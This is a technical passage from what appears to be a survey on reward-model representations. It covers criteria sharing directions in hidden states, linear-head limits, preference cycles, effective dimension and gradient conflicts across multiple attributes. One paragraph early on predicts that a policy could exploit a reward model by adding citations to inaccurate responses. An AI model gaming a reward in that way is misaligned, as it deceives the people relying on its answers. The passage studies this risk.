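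*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) explains why overlap does less harm in this case. If two criteria always have the same value and share one direction, the best linear reading of the first is $\tfrac{1}{2}f_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}f_2$. The second term is crosstalk from the other criterion, but because $f_2 = f_1$, it supplies exactly the missing half of the signal. The same holds for any number of features that vary in at most $m$ independent patterns. The crosstalk is proportional to the signal, and together they give each feature's exact value.

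To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress records of which words, from a set of 10,000, appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. With 200 dimensions, the networks placed words with related meanings close together. These clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but strengthened again when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Sharing directions among correlated features requires smaller weights than keeping each feature at full strength.

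Storing two criteria along one direction helps only while they are correlated, as in the example of "Christmas" in July. If accurate responses in the training data nearly always cite sources, a reward model may store accuracy and citation along one direction. A response with citations and false content would then receive half the credit for accuracy. Policy training could make such responses more common, because adding citations is often easier than being accurate. This prediction follows from the linear model, and the word experiment did not test it.

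### Three criteria in a plane

Three criteria in two dimensions are enough to show how interference can turn a score against the response that earned it. Place their directions at 120 degrees to each other, with length 1, so that each pair has an inner product of $-1/2$. Reading criterion 1 along its own direction gives

$$v_1 \cdot h = f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_2 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_3.$$

A response that meets only criterion 1 scores 1 on that criterion. This score falls to 0.5 if a revision also meets criterion 2, and to 0 if it meets all three criteria. The drop is due to interference, but someone who saw only the scores might mistake it for a trade-off.

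No choice of head can give the three criteria equal weight. The directions add up to zero, so for every $u$,

$$u \cdot v_1 + u \cdot v_2 + u \cdot v_3 = u \cdot (v_1 + v_2 + v_3) = 0.$$

Any head that rewards one criterion must penalize at least one other. Shi and colleagues point out in their survey that a response meeting all three criteria has the same hidden state as one meeting none, so a nonlinear head would fail too.

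The result can be just as bad when the weights are unequal. Suppose the criteria are uncorrelated, have equal variance and should have weights of 5, 5 and 4, like the first three criteria in the bicarbonate rubric. The best linear head subtracts the average weight of 4.67 from each, which leaves effective weights of 0.33, 0.33 and −0.67. Meeting the third criterion should add 4 points but instead lowers the reward. The head captures about 1 percent of the intended reward's variance.

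A ReLU could correct the separate readings for responses that meet exactly one criterion, because the crosstalk on the other two is negative. But good responses usually meet most of a rubric, and response C meets four of the five criteria shown earlier. A network could instead store violations, which are rare among good responses. A nonlinear readout could then use some of that sparsity, but it would not separate the response that meets every criterion from the one that meets none.

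The arrangement is sensible for three separate heads. After rescaling, each head loses a third of its criterion's variance, and the total loss is the minimum possible for two dimensions. Other arrangements have the same total loss and also preserve the equal-weight sum. For example, storing $f_1 + f_2 + f_3$ on one axis and $f_1 - f_2$ on the other makes the equal-weight reward exact, while the heads for the first two criteria each lose a sixth of the variance and the head for the third loses two thirds. Some loss in the separate scores is unavoidable with only two dimensions, but the equal-weight sum fails because the encoder was not trained to preserve it.

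### Encoders trained for the sum and frozen encoders

How much of this loss occurs in practice depends on whether training can still change the encoder, the part of the network that produces the hidden state. If it can, and the only target is one reward, the hidden state tends to shrink towards that target. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) shows this for networks trained to predict one or more numbers. Their final hidden states collapse to roughly as many dimensions as there are targets, so a single target leaves roughly one dimension. The collapse does not happen without regularization, such as weight decay. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) found the same pattern in layers below the last one. When the targets were redundant, collapsed networks learned only as many dimensions as there were independent targets, in line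 with the rank in the formula above.

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, varied the number of independent targets used to train a world model, a network that learns to predict how an environment develops. Four hidden quantities shaped the input images, along with a more conspicuous distracting signal. When the model also had to predict one fixed weighted sum of the four quantities, its state explained 49 percent of the variance in that sum but only 10 percent of the variance in the four quantities together. When it had to predict all four, its state explained 77 percent of their combined variance. In tests with one to four independent combinations as targets, each combination added one direction to the state. Giving a single combination more weight in the training loss added no further directions.

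The pattern disappeared in an environment where every image showed all four quantities clearly. There, the model stored them all just by learning to reconstruct its input, and the reward target made no difference. A reward model built on a pretrained language model may be closer to this case, because pretraining already gave it many features that the reward does not need.

When the encoder is frozen, developers can choose only the head. Earlier training has already set the directions in $V$, so the best head produces the available weighting that causes the least error relative to the intended one. The 120-degree example shows how far apart those two weightings can be. *IntelliAsk* (2026) describes a similar reward model for judging research questions, with a frozen language model and one head per objective trained on human ratings. Its heads are small Transformers, so they can use information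 that a linear head would miss, but they cannot restore distinctions that the frozen states have lost.

### When the weightings belong to users

Research on personalized reward models has tested the case of many weightings with real data. *LoRe* (2025) learns a small set of shared reward directions and gives each user weights for combining them. The number of shared directions limits the rank of all the users' weightings taken together, as $m$ does in the formula. A new user needs only a few comparisons because the shared directions stay fixed.

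*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and an individual deviation. It uses frozen 4,096-dimensional hidden states from an existing reward model. The paper first tests the method on 60 artificial users with known and often opposite preferences. A single reward shared by all users predicted which of two responses a user would prefer only 52 percent of the time. Accuracy was 89 percent with one shared direction and a personal weight that could be positive or negative. LoRe allows only non-negative weights, so it stayed at chance with one direction and needed a second to reach 89 percent. A single direction can therefore serve users with opposite preferences if their weights differ only in sign and size.

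On two datasets of real preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment, the individual deviations did not reliably improve accuracy. On Community Alignment, removing them changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the shared direction was 3 points more accurate than the original reward model. More data per user did not help either. The method could detect strong individual preferences in the PRISM states, since accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent when the researchers inserted an artificial preference.

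For this model, then, hundreds of users behaved almost as if they shared a single weighting. Real users may still differ in ways that are weaker than the artificial preference or that the frozen states do not represent linearly. But having many users or many criteria does not prove that the state needs many dimensions.

### Why separate calls to a judge are different

The derivation assumes that all the heads read one shared state. A judge in isolation mode instead computes a new state for each criterion, so its score for criterion $k$ is

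$$s_k = u \cdot h(\text{prompt}, \text{response}, \text{criterion}_k).$$

There is therefore no common $V$ and no rank limit on the table of scores for all responses and criteria. The judge could even use the same direction for every verdict, with "met" at one end and "not met" at the other. It may still make mistakes, including some caused by superposition within a single call, but the rubric's length does not cause them. Because of this independence, *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* can use verdicts from separate calls as the training target for a judge that sees all the criteria at once.

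Document search is a close parallel, with documents in place of responses and queries in place of criteria. Many search systems store one fixed vector per document and rank documents by their inner products with the query's vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that the number of dimensions limits which sets of documents any query can select by a given margin. They also built a test of very simple queries, such as who likes apples, and leading single-vector models did poorly on it. A language model that read the queries and documents together solved all 1,000 queries.

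The test is weaker evidence for a shortage of dimensions than it first appears. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites later studies that attribute the difficulty mainly to what the models learn, not to the geometry of their vectors. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible margins grows only logarithmically with the number of documents. A search system also only has to rank the correct documents highest, which is easier than reproducing exact scores. A reward head that only has to rank responses may likewise need fewer dimensions than the squared-error formula suggests, but GRPO uses the sizes of the differences between rewards as well as their order.

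### Criteria that rarely occur together

Features that are seldom present together can share a direction with little interference. A reward model with too few dimensions might therefore pair criteria that rarely apply to the same response, but this works only as long as they rarely apply together. That can change during reinforcement learning, because the policy's choices determine which features occur together.

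Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which sharing dimensions between features keeps an agent on the worse of two options. The agent must represent three features in two dimensions. In the first step, it chooses branch S or E, and the environment then activates two of the features. On S, these are features 1 and 3 or features 2 and 3, with equal probability. On E, they are features 1 and 3 or features 1 and 2. In the second step, the agent reports the values of both active features from its hidden state. Its return is a base reward, 0 for S and 0.5 for E, minus the squared errors.

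An agent that always chooses S never sees features 1 and 2 together. The best representation for its data gives these two the same direction and keeps feature 3 at right angles to them. If the agent tried E, features 1 and 2 would appear together half of the time and corrupt each other's readings. An agent that always chooses E would pair features 2 and 3 instead. Without noise, the average returns are:

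| Representation fitted to | Features that share a direction | Return on S | Return on E |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 and 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| E | 2 and 3 | −1 | 0.5 |

Starting from S, the agent correctly finds that E yields less reward under its current representation, so it keeps choosing S, and the resulting data leave the representation unchanged. If it switched to E and refitted the representation, it would receive a reward of 0.5 with the same two dimensions. Shi, Han and colleagues call this a self-confirming superposition trap.

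Choosing E occasionally is not enough to escape. Even if the agent refits its representation perfectly after every small policy change, the two features keep sharing a direction until it chooses E about 38 percent of the time. With the base rewards above, the formulas imply that an agent that initially chooses E less than about 44 percent of the time ends up always choosing S, and one that starts above that threshold ends up always choosing E.

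In this two-step model, with $K$ features and $m$ dimensions, a trap exists for some choice of branches and rewards if and only if $K > m \ge 2$. If every feature must also occur equally often on both branches, $K$ must be at least 4. Sharing can therefore be harmful even when each feature occurs equally often on both branches, because the branches differ in which features occur together.

The researchers then trained neural networks on the three-feature task with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, only 4 of 100 agents that started with a low preference for E ended up favouring it, compared with all 100 that started with a high preference. With 64 dimensions, every agent favoured E, whatever its starting point. In a longer task with four stages, temporarily starting agents at random stages during training improved those with the two-dimensional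 bottleneck in all 20 paired runs. They improved even with frozen encoders, so better control also came from learning to use the existing representation. Similar interventions often helped on public benchmarks, but those gains do not show that superposition was the original problem.

These results concern an agent's representation of its environment, and none of the experiments trained a reward model on a rubric. If a reward model stays fixed during policy training, the policy's responses cannot change its directions, so only the first half of the loop can occur. Two criteria that rarely went together in the reward model's training data might still share a direction, and the policy might then learn to write responses that meet both. If developers regularly retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses, the loop is complete. The researchers prove that, for agents, keeping enough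 weight on data from the best option can preserve its advantage. This suggests that developers who retrain the reward model should keep older and less typical responses in its training data.

### Preferences that no single score can fit

More dimensions would not help when no single score can fit the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies reward models trained on pairwise preferences from many annotators. Suppose three annotators rank three responses from best to worst. The first cares most about accuracy and ranks them 1, 2, 3. The second cares most about completeness and ranks them 2, 3, 1. The third cares most about brevity and ranks them 3, 1, 2. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Each annotator is consistent, but the pooled preferences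 form a cycle, a pattern Condorcet observed in majority votes in the 18th century.

The usual reward model turns a difference in rewards into a probability of preference through the logistic function. To reproduce a probability of 2/3, the difference must be $\log 2$. The rewards would therefore have to satisfy

$$r_1 - r_2 = r_2 - r_3 = r_3 - r_1 = \log 2.$$

The three differences always add up to zero, but here they would have to add up to $3 \log 2$. No scalar reward can do this, even if the network represents every response perfectly.

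Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss, the amount by which it falls short of perfect predictions, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that the representation does not distinguish. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the representation captures but no scalar reward can fit. A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing more preference cycles.

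In the three-response example, the richer representation moves the excess loss from one part to the other without reducing it. If the representation cannot tell responses 1 and 3 apart, the averaged preferences are all even, and the whole excess is embedding loss. If it distinguishes all three responses, the whole excess is agreement cost. In both cases, the best reward gives all three responses the same score, and the excess is about 0.057 per comparison of two different responses.

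Dong and colleagues conclude that both very small and very large representations can be suboptimal. In experiments with synthetic preferences and with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as dimensions were added, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. Extra information does not itself make a good reward harder to represent. If a larger representation contains everything in a smaller one, the head can ignore the addition and return the same rewards, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. If the measured total rises in such a case, the cause must be how the reward was fitted or how the loss was estimated.

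Explicitly aggregated rubrics do not produce such cycles, because each response receives its own total and totals always form a consistent ranking, possibly with ties. If each criterion in the example gave 3, 2 and 1 points to its first, second and third choice, all three responses would receive 6 points. The annotators would still disagree about which response is best, but whoever set equal weights has decided how to settle it.

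## Whether criteria really outnumber the dimensions a reward model uses

The limits on overlap and on linear readouts matter only when there are more criteria than dimensions. A rubric for one prompt has far fewer criteria than a reward model's hidden state has coordinates, but the rubrics across a whole dataset can have far more. A trained network may also use only a small part of its hidden state, in which case fewer criteria would be enough to outnumber the dimensions it uses.

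### Four counts

| Count | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria per prompt | Statements that apply to one response | 2 to 32 in the HealthBench sample, 11.5 on average |
| Distinct criteria in a dataset | Different statements across all prompts | About 48,000 in HealthBench |
| Effective dimension | Independent axes along which scores or hidden states vary | From 3 to about 100 in the estimates below |
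| Hidden width | Coordinates in the final hidden state | 2,048 or 4,096 |

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives these two widths for the language models Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Welch bound gives very different results depending on how we combine the counts. The last column of the next table shows the minimum sum of squared crosstalk weights for a full-strength linear readout, averaged over the criteria.

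| Criteria $K$ | Dimensions $m$ | Largest overlap is at least | Squared crosstalk per criterion is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4,096 | 0 | 0 |
| 48,000 | 4,096 | 0.015 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.6 |

Across the whole HealthBench collection, the forced overlap between any two criteria is tiny, but each criterion can overlap with 47,999 others. If all of them were present at once, the combined crosstalk would be larger than the signal. But only about a dozen criteria apply to any one conversation, and the rest need not add anything to the hidden state. If the criteria have random directions, the typical error in a reading is then about $\sqrt{10.5}/64$, or 0.05, even when the response meets every criterion that applies. In a conversation with 32 criteria, the error is about 0.09.

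Fitting 32 criteria into 20 dimensions causes much more interference, because all 32 can apply to the same response. If the response meets all of them and the crosstalk terms have random signs, the typical error is at least $\sqrt{0.6}$, or 0.77, compared with a signal of 1.

The argument that criteria within one rubric must interfere therefore depends on the reward model having a low effective dimension. But a low measured value doesn't prove that the model has too few dimensions. Twenty dimensions are enough for 32 criteria that vary in only 20 independent patterns. And if a model with 4,096 coordinates uses only 20 dimensions, it could learn to use the other 4,076 with further training. The model has too few dimensions only if the criteria vary in more independent ways than the network can represent.

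### Different wordings of the same criterion

Counting criteria can overstate how many distinct ones there are, because some differ only in wording. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. They asked GPT-4o to suggest reasons for each choice, which produced 4,469 differently worded preferences. GPT-4o then grouped these by meaning into 230 categories. The 21 categories that occurred in at least 1 percent of the comparisons covered more than 89 percent of the original preferences, and "clarity" alone covered 474 of those preferences. When 50 people chose among possible reasons for such preferences, they picked "other" only about 8 percent of the time.

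Vodrahalli and colleagues produced the 21 categories by grouping labels and applying a frequency threshold, which does not measure rank, although they call the categories a low-rank basis. In programming questions, for example, the category "concise" covers both compact code and short replies, and an answer can have one without the other. Two categories may also almost always occur together. The number of independent axes could therefore be higher or lower than 21.

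HealthBench probably contains similar repetition. For example, "Recommends about 150 mEq" and a criterion about the dose of another drug never apply to the same conversation. A reward model could represent both along one direction for a correct dose, if its earlier layers had already identified the correct dose. The final state would then need far fewer than 48,000 directions.

Sparse autoencoders give much larger numbers, but developers choose these numbers rather than measure them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with more than 60,000 features, including one for ethical considerations and one for calculations and programming. The number of features was also chosen by the developers in the autoencoders that Borobia and colleagues studied.

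### How many axes the scores have

Scores offer a more direct estimate. Suppose a table has one row per response and one column per criterion, and let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of its columns. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, define the effective rank as the smallest number of axes that account for 95 percent of the variance:

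$$r_{95} = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i \ge 0.95 \sum_i \lambda_i\Big\}.$$

For disagreement between raters, they use another measure, the participation ratio:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals the number of axes if they all have the same variance and approaches 1 if a single axis dominates. It can differ widely from the effective rank, so an effective dimension means little without knowing which formula was used. For 32 criteria with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the effective rank is 29 and the participation ratio is about 3.7.

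Mukherjee and colleagues had 14 language models judge 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The human reference scores had an effective rank of 4, the maximum, while 11 of the 14 judges had an effective rank of 3 or less. The researchers could not tell whether the judges missed a quality or noticed it but gave it little weight. A judge that recognizes completeness can still have a lower effective rank if it gives nearly every answer the same completeness score, because that criterion then adds little variance. Random rating errors raise effective rank when they are independent across the four criteria, because they add variance along four axes, so noise may explain part of the higher human rank.

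Across 40 judges, including fine-tuned versions, the correlation between effective rank and alignment with human scores was only 0.12. A judge can distinguish four qualities but draw the distinctions differently than people do.

A few factors can explain most of the variance in a set of scores and still miss one criterion almost entirely. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind correlated scores, to GPT-4o's ratings of chatbot answers on five criteria. Three factors explained about 65 percent of the variance. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on the same factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. But the three factors explained only 4 percent of the variance in safety, so a network that kept just these factors would lose almost all the information in the safety scores.

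*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) compares ratings of AI-generated feedback for students and finds that human reviewers' scores were more interdependent across criteria than a language model's. The number of independent dimensions in a table of scores depends on who assigns them as well as on the responses.

### Principal components of reward-model states

Hidden states can contain many more axes than a few criterion scores. Luo and colleagues looked for the ones that matter to preferences. They passed 550,000 pairs of responses through a frozen model and subtracted the hidden state of the rejected response from that of the preferred one:

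$$z = h(\text{preferred}) - h(\text{rejected}).$$

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the variation in $z$ each explains. Each direction can serve as a linear reward head, so a state with 4,096 coordinates gives 4,096 heads without further training.

Their mathematical justification for these heads has an error. They centre $z$, approximate the usual preference loss, and conclude that the best direction $w$ satisfies $c\,\Sigma w = 2\lambda w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $z$, $\lambda$ is a positive penalty on large weights, and $c$ is an unspecified constant. The logistic function gives $c = -1/4$. Since $\Sigma$ has no negative eigenvalues, the only solution is then $w = 0$, so the method has to be judged by its experimental results.

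On RewardBench, a standard test of how often reward models prefer the better response, the first component alone scored 73.5 percent for the reward model based on Gemma-2B and 86.9 percent for a larger one based on Llama, slightly above the 73.3 and 86.2 percent for an ordinary trained head. Other components did best on particular qualities. For humour, the best component of the Gemma model scored 96 percent, compared with 69 percent for the trained head. Luo and colleagues chose the best of 100 components using the test data itself, which inflates such figures somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a gap this large.

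Most of the strong components were among the first 40. In another experiment, the researchers combined the first 100 components and set their weights using five examples from each category. For the Gemma model, this raised average accuracy on five categories from 71 percent with the trained head to 90 percent. Adding more components brought no further gain. But 100 random directions also reached 77 to 85 percent, depending on how the researchers drew them, so part of the improvement comes from having many heads to choose from rather than from these particular components.

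The fitted weights also show that some categories share axes. The weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for both humour and linguistic creativity. The weights for scientific rigour and storytelling correlated at −0.35.

A 32-criterion rubric fits without forced overlap if about 100 dimensions, or even 40, are enough for preferences. But these figures are estimates of what a few broad tests need, not measurements of the rank of the hidden states. Principal components are ordered by variance, so a quality that rarely differs between responses may depend on one of the last components. Luo and colleagues leave open whether those components contain noise or meaningful subtleties. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) uses the reward model's hidden states to refine the advantages in policy training, on the view that they contain useful information that a single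 score discards.

### How many rewards explain the differences between users

Personalized reward models usually assume a low effective dimension. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) arrange preferences in a matrix with one row per user and one column per pair of responses. They approximate this matrix with a small number $J$ of shared rewards, then refine those rewards and each user's weights on them. A new user then has to answer only 10 to 20 questions.

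The success of such a model shows that a few shared rewards are useful, not that users differ in only a few ways. Nor do the shared rewards have to correspond to recognizable criteria. If $\Lambda$ contains the users' weights and $\Phi$ the shared rewards, then for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$\Lambda^\top \Phi = (\Lambda^\top R^{-1})(R\,\Phi).$$

Shenfeld and colleagues point out that many different sets of shared rewards give exactly the same predictions. The data may determine how many dimensions the rewards span but not which axis stands for brevity or accuracy.

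*LoRe* chooses the number of shared rewards by testing values from 2 to 50 on held-out data, but does not report which values it selected. In one experiment, the artificial users are mixtures of ten existing reward models, so ten dimensions are enough by construction. With 40 real annotators of Reddit summaries, the method predicted 66.5 percent of preferences, compared with 63.7 percent for a single shared reward. On PRISM the figures were 71.0 and 62.5 percent, although Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from individual weights on that dataset. The *LoRe* experiment had fewer than four PRISM training examples per user, and with so little data, the number of rewards that predicts best may be lower than the number of ways in which users differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) makes the related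 criticism that such models treat each user's weights as known exactly.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) simulated users who each like or dislike 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or the number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible users. They trained a reward model on these users' choices without specifying the features. If the model learned at least 32 features of its own, its accuracy for new users hardly fell as their preferences became more varied. Models with 32 and with 128 learned features both worked well, so the number of features in a successful model does not show how many features the users' preferences depend on.

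Barreto and colleagues also tried to adapt the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each new user. With ten examples per user, this worked no better than leaving the model unchanged. They suggest that training on pooled preferences had not taught the model the features on which users differ. That would be consistent with the tendency of hidden states to shrink towards a single target. But ten examples are also very few for fitting a whole layer. Luo and colleagues got useful results from five examples, perhaps because they kept the heads fixed and adjusted only their relative weights.

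### What the sparse reward subsystem shows

A different kind of estimate, from research on language models that solve problems, counts coordinates of the hidden state. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a hidden state whether the language model would reach the correct answer. They then removed the inputs the probe weighted least. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1 percent of the coordinates (1 percent of a 4,096-coordinate state is about 40). They call the remaining coordinates value neurons.

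Prediction quality is the probability that a successful attempt receives a higher value than a failed one, so 0.5 is chance. Before the model wrote anything, the average was 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 using question length alone. At the end of the response, the probe mostly scored above 0.8.

To test whether the model depends on these coordinates, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 percent to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75 percent to between 1 and 37 percent, depending on the layer. Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero left it at about 75 percent on average. In the one layer where they also tested factual recall, accuracy rose by 4 points on one benchmark and fell by 3 on another, so the damage was not general. They still call the evidence preliminary, partly because the selected coordinates may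 simply have unusually large values.

These results do not show that separate quality criteria share a few dimensions. The probe predicts one number, the chance of success, and one dimension can in principle hold all the information needed for that, as with a fixed weighted sum. Xu and colleagues make this argument themselves. Coordinates also differ from feature directions, since a single direction can involve every coordinate, and 40 coordinates can hold up to 40 independent directions.

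One of their control experiments bears more directly on whether separate criteria use separate coordinates. They trained a second probe to predict the next token and selected its most important coordinates in the same way. These overlapped with the value neurons by 0.7 percent, compared with 0.5 percent expected by chance. Similar probes for accuracy and completeness in a reward model could show whether the two criteria depend on the same coordinates. To measure interference, researchers would also have to change how well a response meets one criterion and measure how much the other criterion's probe output changed.

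### Why an effective dimension may be low

If someone found that a reward model represents 32 criteria along only 20 axes, there would be three possible explanations. The qualities may occur together in ordinary responses. For example, a response that applies the bicarbonate formula correctly usually also uses the patient's blood values accurately. Raters or judges may have failed to distinguish qualities that differ, for instance by giving well-written answers higher marks for correctness. Or the network may lack the capacity to represent the qualities separately. Each explanation could produce the same number of axes, and more than one could be true.

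An experiment could separate them as follows:

1. Researchers write responses in which the criteria vary independently. Five criteria allow 32 combinations. If nobody can write a certain combination, the criteria have a trade-off or a logical dependency.
2. Experts check which criteria each response meets. Raters and judges then score the same responses. If their scores have fewer axes than the experts' verdicts, even after allowing for random errors, the scoring has blurred the criteria.
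3. Researchers train a readout for each criterion on the reward model's hidden states, using the experts' verdicts, and test it on new responses. If every readout works, the state already keeps the criteria apart, and the low number came from the ordinary responses or their scores.
4. If some readouts fail, researchers retrain the whole reward model on the varied responses with several hidden widths. If the original width now works, the earlier training was at fault. If the error falls only as the width grows, the network lacked room.

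Varying hidden width in the last step makes sense only if the final state is the bottleneck. A network could also fail because its earlier layers do not detect whether a response meets a criterion, and a wider final state would not fix that.

No study discussed here carries out all four steps on one reward model, but several carry out part of the work. Mukherjee and colleagues compared human and judge scores for the same responses. Barreto and colleagues removed rating errors by calculating the preferences from known features. Elhage and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, controlled both the features and the number of dimensions, but in toy networks without a reward. Eldagla and colleagues recovered their artificial preference from frozen reward-model states, so at least that preference had not been lost.

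For a single rubric, there is strong reason to doubt the third explanation, because a final state with thousands of coordinates has ample room for 32 separate criteria. If a reward model merges them, the likelier causes are its training data, its objective or its earlier layers. A shortage of dimensions would require a much narrower bottleneck, or thousands of criteria that vary independently and apply to the same response.

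## What happens when one reward model learns many attributes together

Even with enough dimensions, attributes can interfere while a reward model is learning them. The loss for each attribute changes the weights of the backbone, the network that computes the shared hidden state. A change that makes one score more accurate can make another less accurate, but it can also improve both, because attributes often depend on the same features. For example, correctness and helpfulness both depend on whether a response contains false statements.

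### The cosine test for conflicting gradients

Let $L_k$ be the loss for attribute $k$ and $g_k$ its gradient with respect to the backbone's weights. A small step of size $\eta$ against $g_1$ reduces $L_1$ and changes $L_2$ by about $-\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$. The sign of the inner product therefore shows whether training on the first attribute helps or hurts the second. *GTA* (2025), which trains a text classifier with two losses at once, uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

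$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert\, \lVert g_2 \rVert}.$$

A negative cosine indicates a conflict. PCGrad, a 2020 method described in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), then removes from each gradient the component that works against the other:

$$g_1 \leftarrow g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2.$$

Often, a conflict in this sense only slows training down. Suppose the heads for "applies the formula" and "recommends the safe dose" have length 1 and overlap by 0.3, and both currently give response A a score of 0.5. The correct scores are 1 and 0. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradients with respect to the hidden state are $-0.5\,w_1$ and $0.5\,w_2$, and their cosine is −0.3. A step of size $\eta$ for the formula alone would raise the formula score by $0.5\eta$, but it would also wrongly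 raise the dose score by $0.15\eta$. A step for both raises the formula score by $0.35\eta$ and lowers the dose score by the same amount, so both scores improve at 70 percent of the speed each would have alone.

A joint step makes the first attribute worse only if $-\cos(g_1, g_2)\,\lVert g_2 \rVert > \lVert g_1 \rVert$. With a cosine of −0.3, the second gradient would have to be more than 3.3 times as long as the first. An attribute is therefore most at risk when another has a much larger loss or weight.

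The example moves the hidden state directly, but training changes the weights that produce it. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to those weights and $e_k$ is the error of head $k$, the inner product of the two heads' gradients for one response is $e_1 e_2\, w_1^\top J J^\top w_2$. This can be negative even if the two heads are at right angles. Adding dimensions to the final state may not prevent these conflicts, because they can arise in earlier layers.

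The cosine describes a single small step, so it may not reflect what happens over a whole training run. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) measured an average cosine of −0.0002 between the gradients for hardness and electrical resistivity, yet the number of resistivity examples clearly affected the hardness predictions. Their $R^2$ rose from 0.83 with 1,000 resistivity examples to 0.87 with 5,000, then fell to 0.76 with 25,000. Gradients can also conflict on individual weights when their cosine is positive, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports for a model trained on several phrasings of the same task.

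Removing gradient conflicts may not be worth the effort. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites large comparisons in which ordinary training with tuned task weights matched the specialized methods, and its own experiments suggest the same.

### HelpSteer and ArmoRM

Many early multi-attribute reward models used ratings from *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset of about 37,000 responses. Annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (2024) kept the five attributes but used responses from stronger models. The table shows how closely the other four attributes correlated with helpfulness.

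| Attribute | Correlation in HelpSteer | Correlation in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness because nearly all the newer responses were coherent. The correlations also determine how much of their variance two attributes would lose by sharing a direction. The earlier error formula implies that if a hidden state had room for only one direction, helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 would each lose about 3 percent, while helpfulness and verbosity would each lose 47 percent.

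*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 attributes drawn from HelpSteer and seven other datasets. Two of the attributes were helpfulness ratings, which the researchers kept separate because people had produced one set and GPT-4 the other. They started from an existing single-score reward model with 8 billion parameters, froze its backbone and fitted one linear head per attribute.

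With a frozen backbone, the attributes cannot interfere with each other during training, because each head is a separate regression on the same fixed hidden states. Adding a twentieth attribute would leave the other 19 heads unchanged.

To combine the scores, Wang and colleagues trained a small gating network that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and returns a weight $\gamma_k$ for each attribute. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. A prompt that invites unsafe answers can thus give safety a large weight, while a mathematics problem can give it almost none. Most of the attribute scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so a non-negative combination would have favoured long responses. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute before combining them:

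$$r = \sum_k \gamma_k(\text{prompt})\,\big(s_k - \lambda_k\, s_{\text{verbosity}}\big).$$

Each $\lambda_k$ was chosen so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The correction removes a bias towards length, but it treats every association with length as a bias, so a response that is longer because it contains a necessary explanation also loses points.

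On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model that supplied its backbone. On ordinary chat, ArmoRM scored lower than that model, 96.9 compared with 99.4. The overall gain shows that the frozen states held useful information the original head did not use, although the gating network also learned from about a million preference pairs.

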